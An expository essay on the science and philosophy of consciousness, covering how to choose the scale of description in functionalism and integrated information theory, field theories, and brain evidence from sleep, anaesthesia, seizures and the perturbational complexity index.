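In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block described a dilemma for functionalists. If they describe pain coarsely, as a state that injury causes and that makes a creature withdraw and complain, some things that feel nothing might fit the description. If they include every detail of human psychology or physiology, they exclude any creature with a different nervous system, however much it seems to suffer. Block called the first mistake liberalism and the second chauvinism. More recently, according to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, he has reconsidered the view that consciousness depends partly on the specific biological or "subcomputational" mechanisms that carry out a brain's computations.

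In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that functionalists often compare things at mismatched scales. For example, when functionalists say that a human and an octopus can both be hungry despite having very different brains, they describe hunger coarsely and brains finely. At a finer scale their hunger differs too, since humans and octopuses eat different things and look for food in different ways. Brains can also count as similar if we describe them more coarsely, as neuroscientists often do when they group corresponding areas in different species. So the claim that different brains can share a mental state depends partly on how finely we describe the brains and the state.

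The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2022 that a neuron's function limits what could perform it. If a neuron's only function is to receive and send spikes, an electronic device might replace it. But some neurons also release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through nearby tissue and affects other cells. If effects like this are part of the neuron's function, a replacement has to produce and respond to them as well. The more of these effects we include, the more the replacement has to resemble a living cell. A functionalist who chooses a very fine scale may therefore agree in practice with someone who thinks only biological brains can be conscious.

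Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their framework doesn't settle which scale to use. They require a description to be dynamically closed, meaning that its present coarse state, together with any inputs and interventions, determines the next one. This rules out some descriptions but usually leaves several. For example, we could describe the error-free swapping pair by its four full states, by how many switches are on, or by whether the two switches match, and all three descriptions would be closed. A description that recorded only the left switch would not be closed, because that switch's next state depends on the right one.

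Their main result is that if consciousness depends on a system's organisation, then two systems with the same organisation at the relevant scale have the same conscious properties. They say that leaving the scale open doesn't weaken this result, and logically it doesn't. But two people who accept the result could still disagree about almost every difficult case because they have different scales in mind.

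Kanai and Ma suggest that integrated information, effective information or the roles that parts play under intervention might identify the scale. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai had already noted that such criteria can select different scales in the same system. They also leave open the possibility that a system is conscious at more than one scale.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, organise the debate about consciousness by scale. They distinguish five levels at which the crucial organisation might lie: a system's behaviour, its computations, the causal structure inside it, its organisation as a living thing, and its relations with its environment. They ask people to divide their confidence among the levels and then consider the evidence at each, without choosing a level themselves. This makes disagreements clearer, but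 people still need a reason to favour one level over another. Gidon and colleagues point out that only some levels of computation in a brain give rise to experience, and that it is unclear why.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) go further, arguing that physical facts don't determine which states to distinguish, where a system ends or how its states correspond to those of a computation. They conclude that computations are attributed to a brain by an observer, and that consciousness must depend on something the brain has regardless of any observer, such as the organisation of its metabolism. Ma and Kanai's reply is again that interventions can prove a choice of variables wrong. Interventions can rule out bad descriptions, but this still leaves several good descriptions of the swapping pair.

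### What if no scale stands on its own?

Brains may have no single right scale. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend this view, which they call "biological computationalism". Their essay for Research in Estonia (2026) contrasts software that runs on separate hardware with computing that is spread across levels and tied to physical time and energy. They suggest that a conscious artificial system might have to compute in the second way.

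Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises the view in two claims. The first is that processes at different scales in a living brain are inseparable, and that this uses energy efficiently. The second is that brains consist largely of fluid and so combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical between cells.

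A column and its neurons can't affect each other as two switches can, because setting the number of active neurons in the column means setting the neurons themselves. So it is clearer to call two scales "inseparable" when closure fails, that is, when we can't predict what happens at the coarser scale without details from the finer one.

Metabolism could make scales inseparable in this sense. Suppose 60 of a column's 101 neurons are firing. If they have just started, they may have enough energy to continue. If they have been firing for a long time, some may run short of energy and stop. The coarse description is "60 firing" in both cases, but the column's next state differs. To predict it, we would need to know about the chemistry inside the cells.

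On this point, Milinkovic and Aru's view conflicts with that of Chang and colleagues. If fine detail always improves predictions about groups of neurons, then no group is perfectly closed, and closure can't explain why the brain is conscious. Researchers could test this by measuring how much single-cell recordings improve predictions made from recordings of whole groups. The answer will probably be a matter of degree. If the improvement is tiny, it would be misleading to call the scales inseparable, even though the groups aren't perfectly closed.

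SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) disputes the importance of continuous quantities. People routinely listen to digital copies of analogue recordings. Converting a continuous signal into small steps introduces errors, but analogue systems also vary from one run to the next. If the errors are smaller than this variation, they may make no important difference. This is a good reply to the claim that continuity matters in itself, but it doesn't answer the claim about scales, because a brain could depend on details at several scales even if each detail needed only limited precision.

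SelfAwarePatterns also points out that engineers separate hardware from software to make their systems easier to understand and maintain. Brains evolved without anyone having to understand them, so there was no such reason to keep their levels apart. This makes it more plausible that a brain's scales are entangled, but it also explains the entanglement without appealing to consciousness.

### Metabolism and large-scale patterns

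The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a reason why several scales might matter to experience. Metabolism takes place among molecules a few millionths of a millimetre across, where constant random motion makes everything behave quite differently from the parts of an ordinary machine. He also thinks that large-scale rhythms of electrical activity may contribute to experience, alongside the signals that pass between cells. A diagram of which neurons excite which others would leave out both the metabolism and the rhythms. On this view, a system could copy the diagram perfectly and still lack much of what makes a brain conscious.

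In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth also argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If he is right, the processes that keep a neuron alive, and not just its switching, could be part of the basis of experience. That would make it harder to justify ignoring everything smaller than a neuron.

One difficulty is explaining what metabolism contributes. Every living cell has a metabolism, including liver cells, so metabolism alone can't distinguish the parts of the body that support experience from the parts that don't. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that an artificial process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. Kanai and Ma likewise ask defenders of biological views to identify a causal role that only the biological material could play. Godfrey-Smith's large-scale rhythms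 are a partial answer, since they are a specific feature of brains. But rhythms can also arise in other materials, so they don't show that a conscious system has to be alive.

Inseparable scales aren't enough for consciousness either. In a fast river, large eddies break into smaller ones, and details of the small eddies eventually affect the large ones. Predicting the river's flow far ahead therefore requires information at many scales, but hardly anyone thinks the river has experiences. So inseparability is at most one condition among several. It would also need a limit on how fine the relevant scales can be, because nobody thinks a person's experience depends on every detail of the particles in her brain.

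Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, also propose an account of consciousness without a privileged scale. It assumes only quantum information theory and applies from the scale of molecules upwards. Milinkovic and Aru's account requires all the relevant scales of a brain to work together, whereas Fields and colleagues apply the same concepts at each scale. Their approach makes it easier to study simple organisms without neurons. But it increases the number of possible subjects, so someone who adopts it needs another way to explain why a person seems to have only one experience at a time.

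### Fields instead of units

The difficulties of choosing units would disappear if consciousness had a physical basis without units, such as the electromagnetic field. A field has a value at every point in space, so we can describe it without first dividing it into neurons or columns.

In 2014, the physicist and neuroscientist Adam Barrett proposed defining integrated information from the state of a field, and he and his colleagues have since developed the idea. Physics associates a field with each kind of fundamental particle, and in principle any of these fields might generate consciousness. But Barrett and his colleagues think only the electromagnetic field can form sufficiently complex patterns. Neurons would still be essential, as the "scaffolding" that allows such a pattern to arise in a brain.

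The best argument for this approach is that it fits fundamental physics. If consciousness is as basic as IIT's proponents believe, its physical basis should probably appear in our most basic description of the world, which contains fields but no neurons or logic gates. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that a theory of fields might lead to better proxies, because most measurements of brain activity are of continuous quantities, such as voltages. The argument from physics is much weaker for someone who thinks consciousness is a higher-level feature of the world, as digestion is, because a theory of such a feature doesn't have to begin with fields.

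The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden has defended an electromagnetic field theory of consciousness since the early 2000s. A single neuron firing changes the brain's field only slightly, but when many fire together their effects add up. McFadden cites evidence that neurons fire in closer synchrony when people become aware of a stimulus. He proposes that the field combines information from across the brain and influences which neurons fire next. Without that influence, a person's experience could not affect what she says about it.

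Fields also extend beyond the brain, so these theories need a rule for where one subject ends and another begins. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy suggested in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023) that the topology of the electromagnetic field (features of its shape that survive stretching and bending) could divide it into separate pockets, whose boundaries wouldn't depend on an observer's choice of units. The proposal still needs evidence that brains contain pockets of the right size and that these change when people lose consciousness.

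Fields probably don't remove the problem of scale. The voltage across a neuron's membrane is about 70 millivolts over about 7 nanometres, which gives a field of about ten million volts per metre. The field is usually no more than a few volts per metre in the fluid between neurons, and it is far stronger inside atoms than at the membrane. If we describe the field in full detail, atoms dominate it, and a living brain looks much like any other piece of warm tissue. The patterns that neuroscientists associate with thought appear only after we average the field over a larger region, and someone still has to decide how large that region should be.

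It is also unclear how the parts of a field would affect one another. In classical physics, electromagnetic waves in empty space pass through each other unchanged, as two torch beams do when they cross. For one pattern in the brain's field to affect another, the influence has to pass through charged matter, including the neurons. So a theory that requires causal dependence has to include the neurons as more than physical support for the field. A theory that uses only the field's shape at one moment avoids this difficulty only by dropping the requirement of causal dependence.

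Critics of field theories sometimes point to MRI scanners, whose magnetic fields are more than a billion times stronger than the brain's own. People inside a scanner hear loud noises and sometimes feel dizzy, but they remain conscious. A defender can reply that a steady, nearly uniform magnetic field adds strength without adding any pattern, and has little effect on how neurons fire. That reply is fair, but it implies that the relevant property is a specific pattern in the field, and defenders have to specify which one.

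### How the rules compare

The answers differ in whether they require causal dependence as well as in which scale they favour.

| Approach | What determines the scale | Scale it favours in a brain | Must parts affect one another? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIT | The highest φs | Unknown, with neurons or minicolumns as informed guesses | Yes | Nobody can carry out the search, and φs is undefined for many descriptions |
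| Informational closure | Present states predict future states and carry information about the environment | Probably groups of neurons, and possibly several scales at once | No | Perfect closure may be impossible, and unrelated systems can count as one |
| Functional role | The organisation that makes a system a mind | Often neurons, but the theory leaves this open | Yes, if internal mechanisms count | Several scales can fit equally well, and each gives different answers about which systems match |
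| No single scale | Nothing, because the relevant processes span several scales | Molecules, cells and large-scale activity together | Yes | Rivers also have scales that are hard to separate, and the role of metabolism is unclear |
| Continuous fields | The shape of a field replaces the choice of units | Patterns in the electromagnetic field, with no basic units | Not if only the field's shape at one moment matters | The theory still has to choose a boundary and how much to smooth the field |

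## What do studies of the brain show about dependence and spatial scale?

The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head that helps control movement, is rather like a camera sensor. It holds most of the human brain's neurons, but they work in largely separate circuits. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues estimated that an adult man's brain has about 86 billion neurons, with 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. If we treat each neuron as either firing or silent, the cerebellum has 2^53,000,000,000 times as many possible states as the cortex.

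People without a cerebellum are still conscious. In 2015, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who came to hospital complaining of dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked without help until she was seven, and her speech was slightly slurred, but she was conscious and could describe her symptoms.

Popular accounts of people born without a cerebellum often exaggerate how well they do. *Small but Mighty*, a 2024 paper on myths about the cerebellum, points out that every well-studied case involved problems with both movement and thinking, such as late walking and delayed language. The condition is also very rare, and according to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a 2022 case study, small remnants of the cerebellum usually remain and the few reports on living patients are inconsistent.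 These qualifications weaken the case that the cerebellum is dispensable, but they matter less to the question of consciousness, because a person who learns to talk late can still see and feel pain.

IIT attributes the cerebellum's small contribution to consciousness to the lack of connections between its modules. In 2005 Tononi illustrated this with simulations, using the early definition of Φ based on noise injection. In a network of three separate eight-element modules, Φ was 20 bits for each module but only 5 bits for the whole network. A single eight-element network, with connections chosen to maximise Φ, reached 74 bits.

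The comparison with a camera isn't exact, because neurons within a cerebellar module do affect one another. The cerebellum also differs from the cortex in other ways that could explain why it contributes little to consciousness. A supporter of global workspace theory, for example, could say the reason is that it doesn't broadcast information across the brain. So the cerebellum is good evidence for the insufficiency claim, but it supports the dependence claim no more than it supports any other claim that explains the same facts.

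Finding which parts of the brain a person can lose and still be conscious is also more informative than finding which parts are necessary, because a part can be necessary for consciousness without belonging to the conscious system. Damage to the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, can cause a coma, but Tononi thinks this network works mostly like an external switch for the cortex. In one of his simulations, a cortex-like network of eight elements had a Φ of 61 bits. Adding a ninth element that sent signals to all the others produced a larger system with a Φ of only 10 bits, so the ninth element stayed outside the main complex.

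### When neurons all do the same thing

In an absence seizure, a child stares into space for a few seconds, doesn't answer, and then carries on as if nothing had happened. Tononi notes that neurons fire rapidly and in synchrony during such a seizure, yet consciousness seems to disappear. He suggests that the cortex can no longer produce enough different patterns of activity, though in 2005 he supported this with his own unpublished simulations.

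Studies of other seizures fit his suggestion. In 2009 Arthuis and colleagues used electrodes inside the brain to study seizures that began in the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. Seizures that impaired consciousness had more synchrony between distant brain regions than those that didn't.

Neurons are strongly coupled during a seizure, but this need not count against the dependence claim, because strong coupling can reduce causal dependence. Suppose a network has 101 neurons, each connected to every other, and each fires at the next step if most of the network is firing now. The next state can only be all firing or all silent. Changing one neuron affects that state only if the other 100 are split exactly 50–50, which is true of about 8 per cent of their possible arrangements. Once the whole network is firing, an experimenter would have to silence 51 neurons at once to change what happens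 next.

This is only a toy model, and a child who doesn't respond during a seizure may still have experiences that she later forgets. But the model shows why synchrony is a poor measure of dependence. Tononi regards synchrony as neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. *Illuminating consciousness*, a 2026 review, says that synchrony in fast rhythms called gamma oscillations can persist under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep.

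Deep sleep raises the same puzzle in a healthy brain. Neurons in the cortex fire almost as often, on average, as they do in quiet wakefulness, and their wiring hasn't changed. But about once a second, nearly all of them fall silent together. In a computer model of part of the visual system, Tononi and Sean Hill found that different stimuli had different effects in the waking mode, while in the sleeping mode any stimulus made the whole network either fire or fall silent.

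### Stimulating the sleeping brain

Researchers can look for this change in people by stimulating one part of the cortex and recording how the rest responds. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sends a brief magnetic pulse from a coil held against the head, making neurons beneath the coil fire. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Because the pulse comes from outside the brain, it is a crude version of the intervention in the definition of causal dependence.

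In 2005, the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini, Tononi and their colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, in six volunteers, both awake and asleep. When the volunteers were awake, an initial response after about 15 milliseconds led to a series of waves that reached connected areas several centimetres away. In deep sleep, the initial response was stronger but died out quickly and didn't spread beyond the stimulated area.

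In 2007, the researchers stimulated other parts of the sleeping cortex and found a different pattern from this apparent loss of integration. Some pulses set off a large slow wave that spread widely across the brain, much like the natural waves of deep sleep. The areas could still affect one another, but the response was simple and much the same each time.

Anaesthetics produce both patterns. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave propofol, xenon or ketamine to three groups of six volunteers. Under propofol, the response to a pulse stayed near the coil. Under xenon, it spread widely but as a uniform wave. Neither group reported any experience on waking. The ketamine group was just as unresponsive but later described vivid dreams, and their brains had responded to the pulses much as they did in wakefulness. Without the ketamine group, we might suspect that the method detects only whether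 people can respond.

### The perturbational complexity index

In 2013 Adenauer Casali and colleagues turned these observations into a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers calculate it in four steps, which *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) also outlines:

1. They stimulate the same place many times and average the recordings, which removes most activity unrelated to the pulse.
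2. They estimate where in the cortex the activity came from. They then make a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enter 1 wherever the response is statistically significant and 0 everywhere else.
3. They compress the table with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, as software for compressing computer files does.
4. They adjust the result for the proportion of 1s and 0s, so that a completely random table would score about 1.

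If the response stays near the coil, most rows contain only 0s. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the rows are identical. Both tables compress well, so PCI is low. PCI is high only if the pulse reliably produces different effects in different places. Independent noisy neurons wouldn't score highly either, because a pulse to some of them would have no reliable effect on the rest.

Casali and colleagues tested the index on 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* (2016) also lists the ranges for the first two groups of patients below.

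| Condition | PCI |
| --- | --- |
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep sleep, or anaesthesia with midazolam, xenon or propofol | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but with no signs of awareness) | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (weak or inconsistent signs of awareness) | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |

A larger study followed, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016). It first examined 102 healthy people and 48 patients with brain injuries, all of whom could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

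That perfect score slightly overstates the cut-off's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit the same data. In a fairer test on new patients, it identified 36 of 38 who were minimally conscious, or 94.7 per cent. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, a smaller study from 2020, found a sensitivity of 92 per cent with the same cut-off.

These percentages show how often PCI detects consciousness in patients whose behaviour also shows it. Nobody can calculate its accuracy in patients who show no behavioural signs. Casarotto and colleagues found high values in 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. These could be false alarms, but *Illuminating consciousness* describes evidence that some such patients can answer questions by changing their brain activity at will, so hidden consciousness is a serious possibility.

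Recent results suggest that PCI is better at detecting consciousness than at measuring its amount. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review, reports that the drug tiagabine lowered PCI to values between those of wakefulness and unconsciousness, without any obvious change in people's consciousness. People with schizophrenia also had lower values than healthy people, though they were clearly awake. In the 2020 study, minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour had no higher PCI than those with simpler behaviour.

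The 2026 review also describes people who were awake after a stroke. When researchers stimulated tissue near the damage, it responded as if it were asleep, with a large slow wave and a brief silence that interrupted causal interactions. The cortex elsewhere could respond normally. A conscious person can therefore have areas where causal dependence has broken down, which we would expect if only some of the cortex supports experience at any moment. In some patients, the ordinary EEG showed no slow waves, and researchers could detect the problem only by stimulating the tissue.

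Intervening on the brain has an advantage over only recording its activity, because recordings alone may not show whether someone is conscious. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* notes growing evidence that patients can be conscious even when slow activity dominates their ordinary EEG. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026), patterns of activity that represent similar things can also occur with and without consciousness. But *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) proposes a measure that, unlike the Perturbational Complexity Index (PCI), doesn't require stimulating the brain with a pulse. If such measures prove as accurate as PCI, its success will be weaker evidence that causal dependence, rather than complex activity,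 is what matters for consciousness.

### Why PCI is not an estimate of Φ

IIT inspired PCI, but PCI is only a proxy for Φ, like the other practical measures, because Φ isn't defined for a brain. Barrett and colleagues compare such proxies to gross domestic product, which economists use as a guide to a country's standard of living although no formula connects the two. A proxy differs from an approximation, such as the path that Newton's theory of gravity gives for a rocket. Physicists can calculate that path more accurately with Einstein's theory and set a limit on the error.

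Researchers have related PCI to an earlier version of Φ in small systems of logic gates, but Barrett and colleagues say no such link is possible for a realistic model of a whole brain. They point out that the practical measures reflect at most two of IIT's six axioms, by measuring differentiation and integration. PCI doesn't test the exclusion postulate, for example, because nobody compares its value across every overlapping system in the brain.

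Other theories predict much the same results. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's mathematical quantities, from weak IIT, which looks only for features of brain activity that help to explain experience. The findings fit both, as well as the older dynamic core hypothesis. Arguably they also fit global workspace theory, because if a conscious brain can broadcast information widely, a pulse to one area should have widespread and varied effects.

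This overlap is a problem for strong IIT but not for the dependence claim, since all these theories require areas of the brain to affect one another. PCI can't identify the scale of the units, because a magnetic pulse affects a patch of cortex containing a huge number of neurons, and each EEG electrode picks up activity from a still larger region. In animals, researchers can calculate versions of the index using electrodes inside the brain that record spikes from small groups of neurons. These versions might eventually allow comparisons between scales.

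### How few neurons make a difference?

Experiments on mice and rats can work at much finer scales. In 2008, Daniel Huber and colleagues made neurons in the mouse cortex sensitive to light and trained the mice to report when a flash made some of those neurons fire. The mice could detect a single spike in each of about 300 neurons, or a short burst of spikes in each of about 60. That year, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht found that rats sometimes responded to stimulation of a single neuron, though the effect was weak and varied from cell to cell.

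The most precise estimate comes from Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020), who could choose which neurons in a mouse's cortex to activate. The mice could detect the stimulation only when it activated at least about 14 neurons, and this minimum changed as they learned the task. Activating more than about 37 neurons improved detection little further. The stimulated neurons tended to suppress their neighbours, which makes the mice's sensitivity more surprising.

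The experiment shows that small groups of neurons can influence behaviour, but not that the units of experience are small. Even if the intrinsic units of IIT are two-state columns of about 100 neurons, 14 neurons could be enough to change an experience. A single neuron could switch a column that was already close to its threshold, and the 14 neurons could also lie in several columns and affect others further along.

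A mouse licks a spout to show that it has detected the stimulation, but training might teach it to do so without feeling anything, as may happen in blindsight. Even if the mouse did feel something, the number of neurons needed to trigger the experience isn't the number that supports it, because a few neurons can activate many more.

### Dependence inside a single neuron

Anaesthesia may interrupt causal dependence at a scale smaller than the neuron. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons have a cell body deep in the cortex and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches towards the surface. The upper part of this branch receives many signals from other areas of the cortex, while the lower parts of the cell receive more signals from the senses. In awake animals, a signal at the top of the branch can strongly affect whether the cell body fires.

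In *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2020), Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to stimulate the upper branches of these neurons in mice. When the mice were awake, this changed how the cell bodies fired. Under several anaesthetics, the effect largely disappeared, even though the branches still responded. They could also break the connection between branches and cell bodies in awake mice by blocking certain receptors, including some that respond to acetylcholine, a chemical that helps keep the brain alert.

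This break happens inside individual neurons, but it also stops signals from one area of the cortex from influencing the output of another, which would reduce dependence between neurons and between whole areas. A description that treats each neuron as a unit that either fires or doesn't would still include the change, as a difference in how the cell responds to its inputs. The result gives a detailed mechanism by which anaesthesia could disconnect the brain, but it fits several views about which scale matters and doesn't show that the units of consciousness must be smaller than neurons.

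It also doesn't show that the break causes unconsciousness, since anaesthetics change many other things. A more direct test would be to break the connection in a large part of an awake animal's cortex, leave everything else as normal as possible, and see whether the animal still showed signs of consciousness.

### Do areas of the cortex stay in step?

The best-known test of IIT at the scale of whole brain areas comes from the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories agreed on their predictions before data collection began. The study, published in *Nature* in 2025, recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It used MRI scanners, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the brain.

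IIT's supporters expected the basis of visual experience to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. They predicted that areas there which respond to particular kinds of object, such as faces, would stay in synchrony with early visual areas for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony soon after the picture appeared. The consortium concluded that this failure challenged IIT's claim that connections within the network specify the experience. (Other results went against predictions of global workspace theory.)

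The failed prediction counts against IIT because the theory's own supporters chose it, but it is weaker evidence against the dependence claim. Synchrony is a form of correlation, so it can occur without causal dependence, and two areas can affect each other without being synchronized. Tononi had written in 2005 that consciousness can occur with little synchrony. Doctors had also placed the electrodes to locate seizures, so few pairs of electrodes covered the relevant areas. A defender of IIT can reasonably cite these points, but they would have been better reasons not to make the prediction.

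### Could any experiment isolate causal structure?

The studies so far compare conditions that differ in many ways. Sleep, anaesthesia and seizures alter both what neurons do and how they affect one another, and people in these conditions can't report anything at the time. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, doubt that such comparisons could ever identify the right level for describing the brain. Even a measure that perfectly predicted awareness under anaesthesia would rely on what patients said after waking. It is hard to see how their answers could show whether neurons or larger areas were the right units, or whether the cerebellum contributed anything.

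Fekete and colleagues consider using a successful measure to search for "hotspots", the sets of parts where its value is highest. If the value consistently rose when researchers added the cerebellum to the cortex, that would be a reason to include the cerebellum. If a split brain had two separate peaks, that would support the idea that it contained two minds. But Fekete and colleagues regard this method as ad hoc, because nobody could check the measure directly in the cases where it gave new information.

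The unfolding argument goes further. Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog presented it in 2019 against what they call causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Their main targets were IIT and recurrent processing theory. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or do.
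2. For any network with feedback loops, there is a feedforward network, with no loops, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in any experiment.
4. Causal structure theories imply that the first network can be conscious and the second can't.
5. If we accept the reports of both networks, these theories are false. If we dismiss the second network's reports, no experiment can show whether the theories are true.

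To see how unfolding works, suppose each press of a button switches a lamp between off and on. We could build this with a single unit that keeps its state until the next press and then reverses it. The unit's next state depends on its present state, so it has a loop. We could instead send a record of each press down a long chain of units and have a final unit turn the lamp on whenever the chain contains records of an odd number of presses. Each unit affects only units further along, so there are no loops. The two lamps behave identically, but by the original formula the first device has a φs of 1 and the second has a φs of 0.

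The second device needs a longer chain for each extra step it has to remember. At one step per second, it would need a chain of 86,400 steps to match the first device for a day. An unfolded brain would be absurdly large, but the argument requires only that such a network be possible.

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the argument reduces the science of consciousness to a kind of behaviourism, in which only inputs and outputs count. They think people's first-person knowledge of their own experience is also evidence, and that a theory can start from it. On this approach, scientists could develop a theory by studying people, whose brains are similar, and then apply it to systems whose reports they have less reason to trust. We already do something like this when we don't believe a recorded voice saying "I'm in pain".

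Marius Usher disputed the second step in 2021. He argued that the mathematical results behind it concern fixed relations between inputs and outputs, and don't guarantee that the two networks will match in their timing or in how they respond to damage and disturbance. The two lamps, for example, respond differently to disturbance. If someone briefly forces the first lamp into the wrong state, it stays wrong, because its own state is its only memory. The second lamp corrects itself at the next step, because it works out its state again from the record of presses.

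Usher is right that interventions can distinguish the two devices, and magnetic pulses to the brain use the same principle. Albantakis and Tononi point out that an observer can work out a system's whole transition probability matrix without interfering if the system passes through all its possible states. But knowing which device has a loop doesn't tell us whether the loop matters to experience. To learn that, we need an independent sign of experience, and both devices provide the same signs.

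Herzog, Schurger and Doerig made a similar point in their 2022 rejoinder, arguing that science can study first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relation between them. If experience could disappear while every report stayed the same, it would have no effect on what people say, and we would have no reason to trust their reports about it, including those that support IIT's axioms.

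The rejoinder is stronger against someone who claims to have tested IIT's conclusion that feedforward networks aren't conscious than against someone who infers it from the human evidence. The PCI studies show that dependence between brain areas varies with people's reports, and scientists often extend a theory to cases they can't check. But the inference is only as strong as the reasons for attributing consciousness to causal structure rather than to something else that changes when a person falls asleep. The brain evidence alone doesn't supply those reasons, because an experiment that changed only the causal structure, such as a perfect neural replay, would leave the reports unchanged.

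Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel argued in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021) that almost any theory, not just causal structure theories, faces this difficulty if we can change the inner workings that the theory links to experience without changing a system's reports. A theory could avoid the problem if its predictions about experience were based directly on reports or behaviour, but then no report could ever falsify it.

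## Does it matter how fast the parts affect one another?

If a person's brain and everything around it ran at half speed, she would give the same reports in the same order, so we couldn't detect this change from her reports alone either. Speed raises two questions. The first is how long a single step of experience lasts in an ordinary brain, which experiments can help answer. The second is whether a system that did everything a brain does, but a million times more slowly, would be conscious at all. The answer to that depends almost entirely on argument.

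### Steps that are too short or too long

Suppose each switch in the noisy swapping pair takes 10 milliseconds to copy the other, still with a 10 per cent chance of error. An experimenter forces A on for a moment and then checks B. After 5 milliseconds she finds no effect, because the signal hasn't arrived. After 10 milliseconds, B is on in 90 per cent of trials. The signal then travels back to A and returns to B, with a chance of error on each trip, so B is on in about 76 per cent of trials after 30 milliseconds and 54 per cent after 110, which is hardly better than chance.

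A longer step can still raise φs for a group of units. In the earlier black-boxing example, a signal needed two steps to get from one half's output to the other's, so measuring over a single step would have missed the influence. But Marshall and colleagues argue that a longer step can never raise φs for a single unit, because each extra update adds noise.

That holds for the original formula, but the 2025 revision seems to change it. The table shows a single switch that copies its own state with a 10 per cent chance of error at each update.

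| Length of the step | Chance that the switch ends in the state it started in | Original φs | Revised φs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 update | 90 per cent | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 2 updates | 82 per cent | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 updates | 76 per cent | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 updates | 70 per cent | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A longer step creates the uncertainty that raises the revised formula's value. If IIT's rules for units allow these longer steps, the two formulas give different lengths for this switch's step.

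### How finely do people perceive time?

The brain can use differences of a few microseconds between a sound's arrival at the two ears, but people hear such a difference as a location. According to White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, they don't hear two successive sounds until the difference reaches about 5 milliseconds. Other judgements have quite different thresholds:

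| What people have to judge | Approximate threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a sound contains a silent gap | 2 milliseconds |
| Whether they heard one sound or two, one at each ear | 5 milliseconds |
| Which of two sights, sounds or touches came first | 20 milliseconds in one study, over 40 in another |
| Whether they felt one electrical pulse or two | 50 milliseconds |

Some of these numbers also depend on how researchers define success. The 20-millisecond figure is the gap at which people got the order right 75 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, the threshold would have been about 40 milliseconds.

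Many scientists have suspected that experience comes in discrete frames, like a film. A frame is usually defined as a period within which all events seem simultaneous. The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen and his colleagues have proposed that attention samples the visual world 7 to 13 times a second, which would give frames of about 80 to 140 milliseconds.

Some of the evidence offered for the idea that we see in snapshots comes from an illusion. A disc with black and white spokes, turning under steady light, sometimes seems to reverse direction, as wagon wheels do in old films. People report this most often when the pattern at each spot alternates about ten times a second. But White points out that even at that rate they reported it on no more than 30 per cent of trials, and that it takes at least 14 seconds of watching to appear. When people watch two patterns at once, one can seem to reverse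 while the other doesn't, although both should reverse together if the whole visual scene came in snapshots.

The thresholds for telling visual events apart in time are a more direct problem for the idea that perception comes in frames. If frames lasted 140 milliseconds, two flashes 10 milliseconds apart would fall in the same frame 93 per cent of the time and should then seem simultaneous. But several studies have found that people can distinguish visual events less than 10 milliseconds apart.

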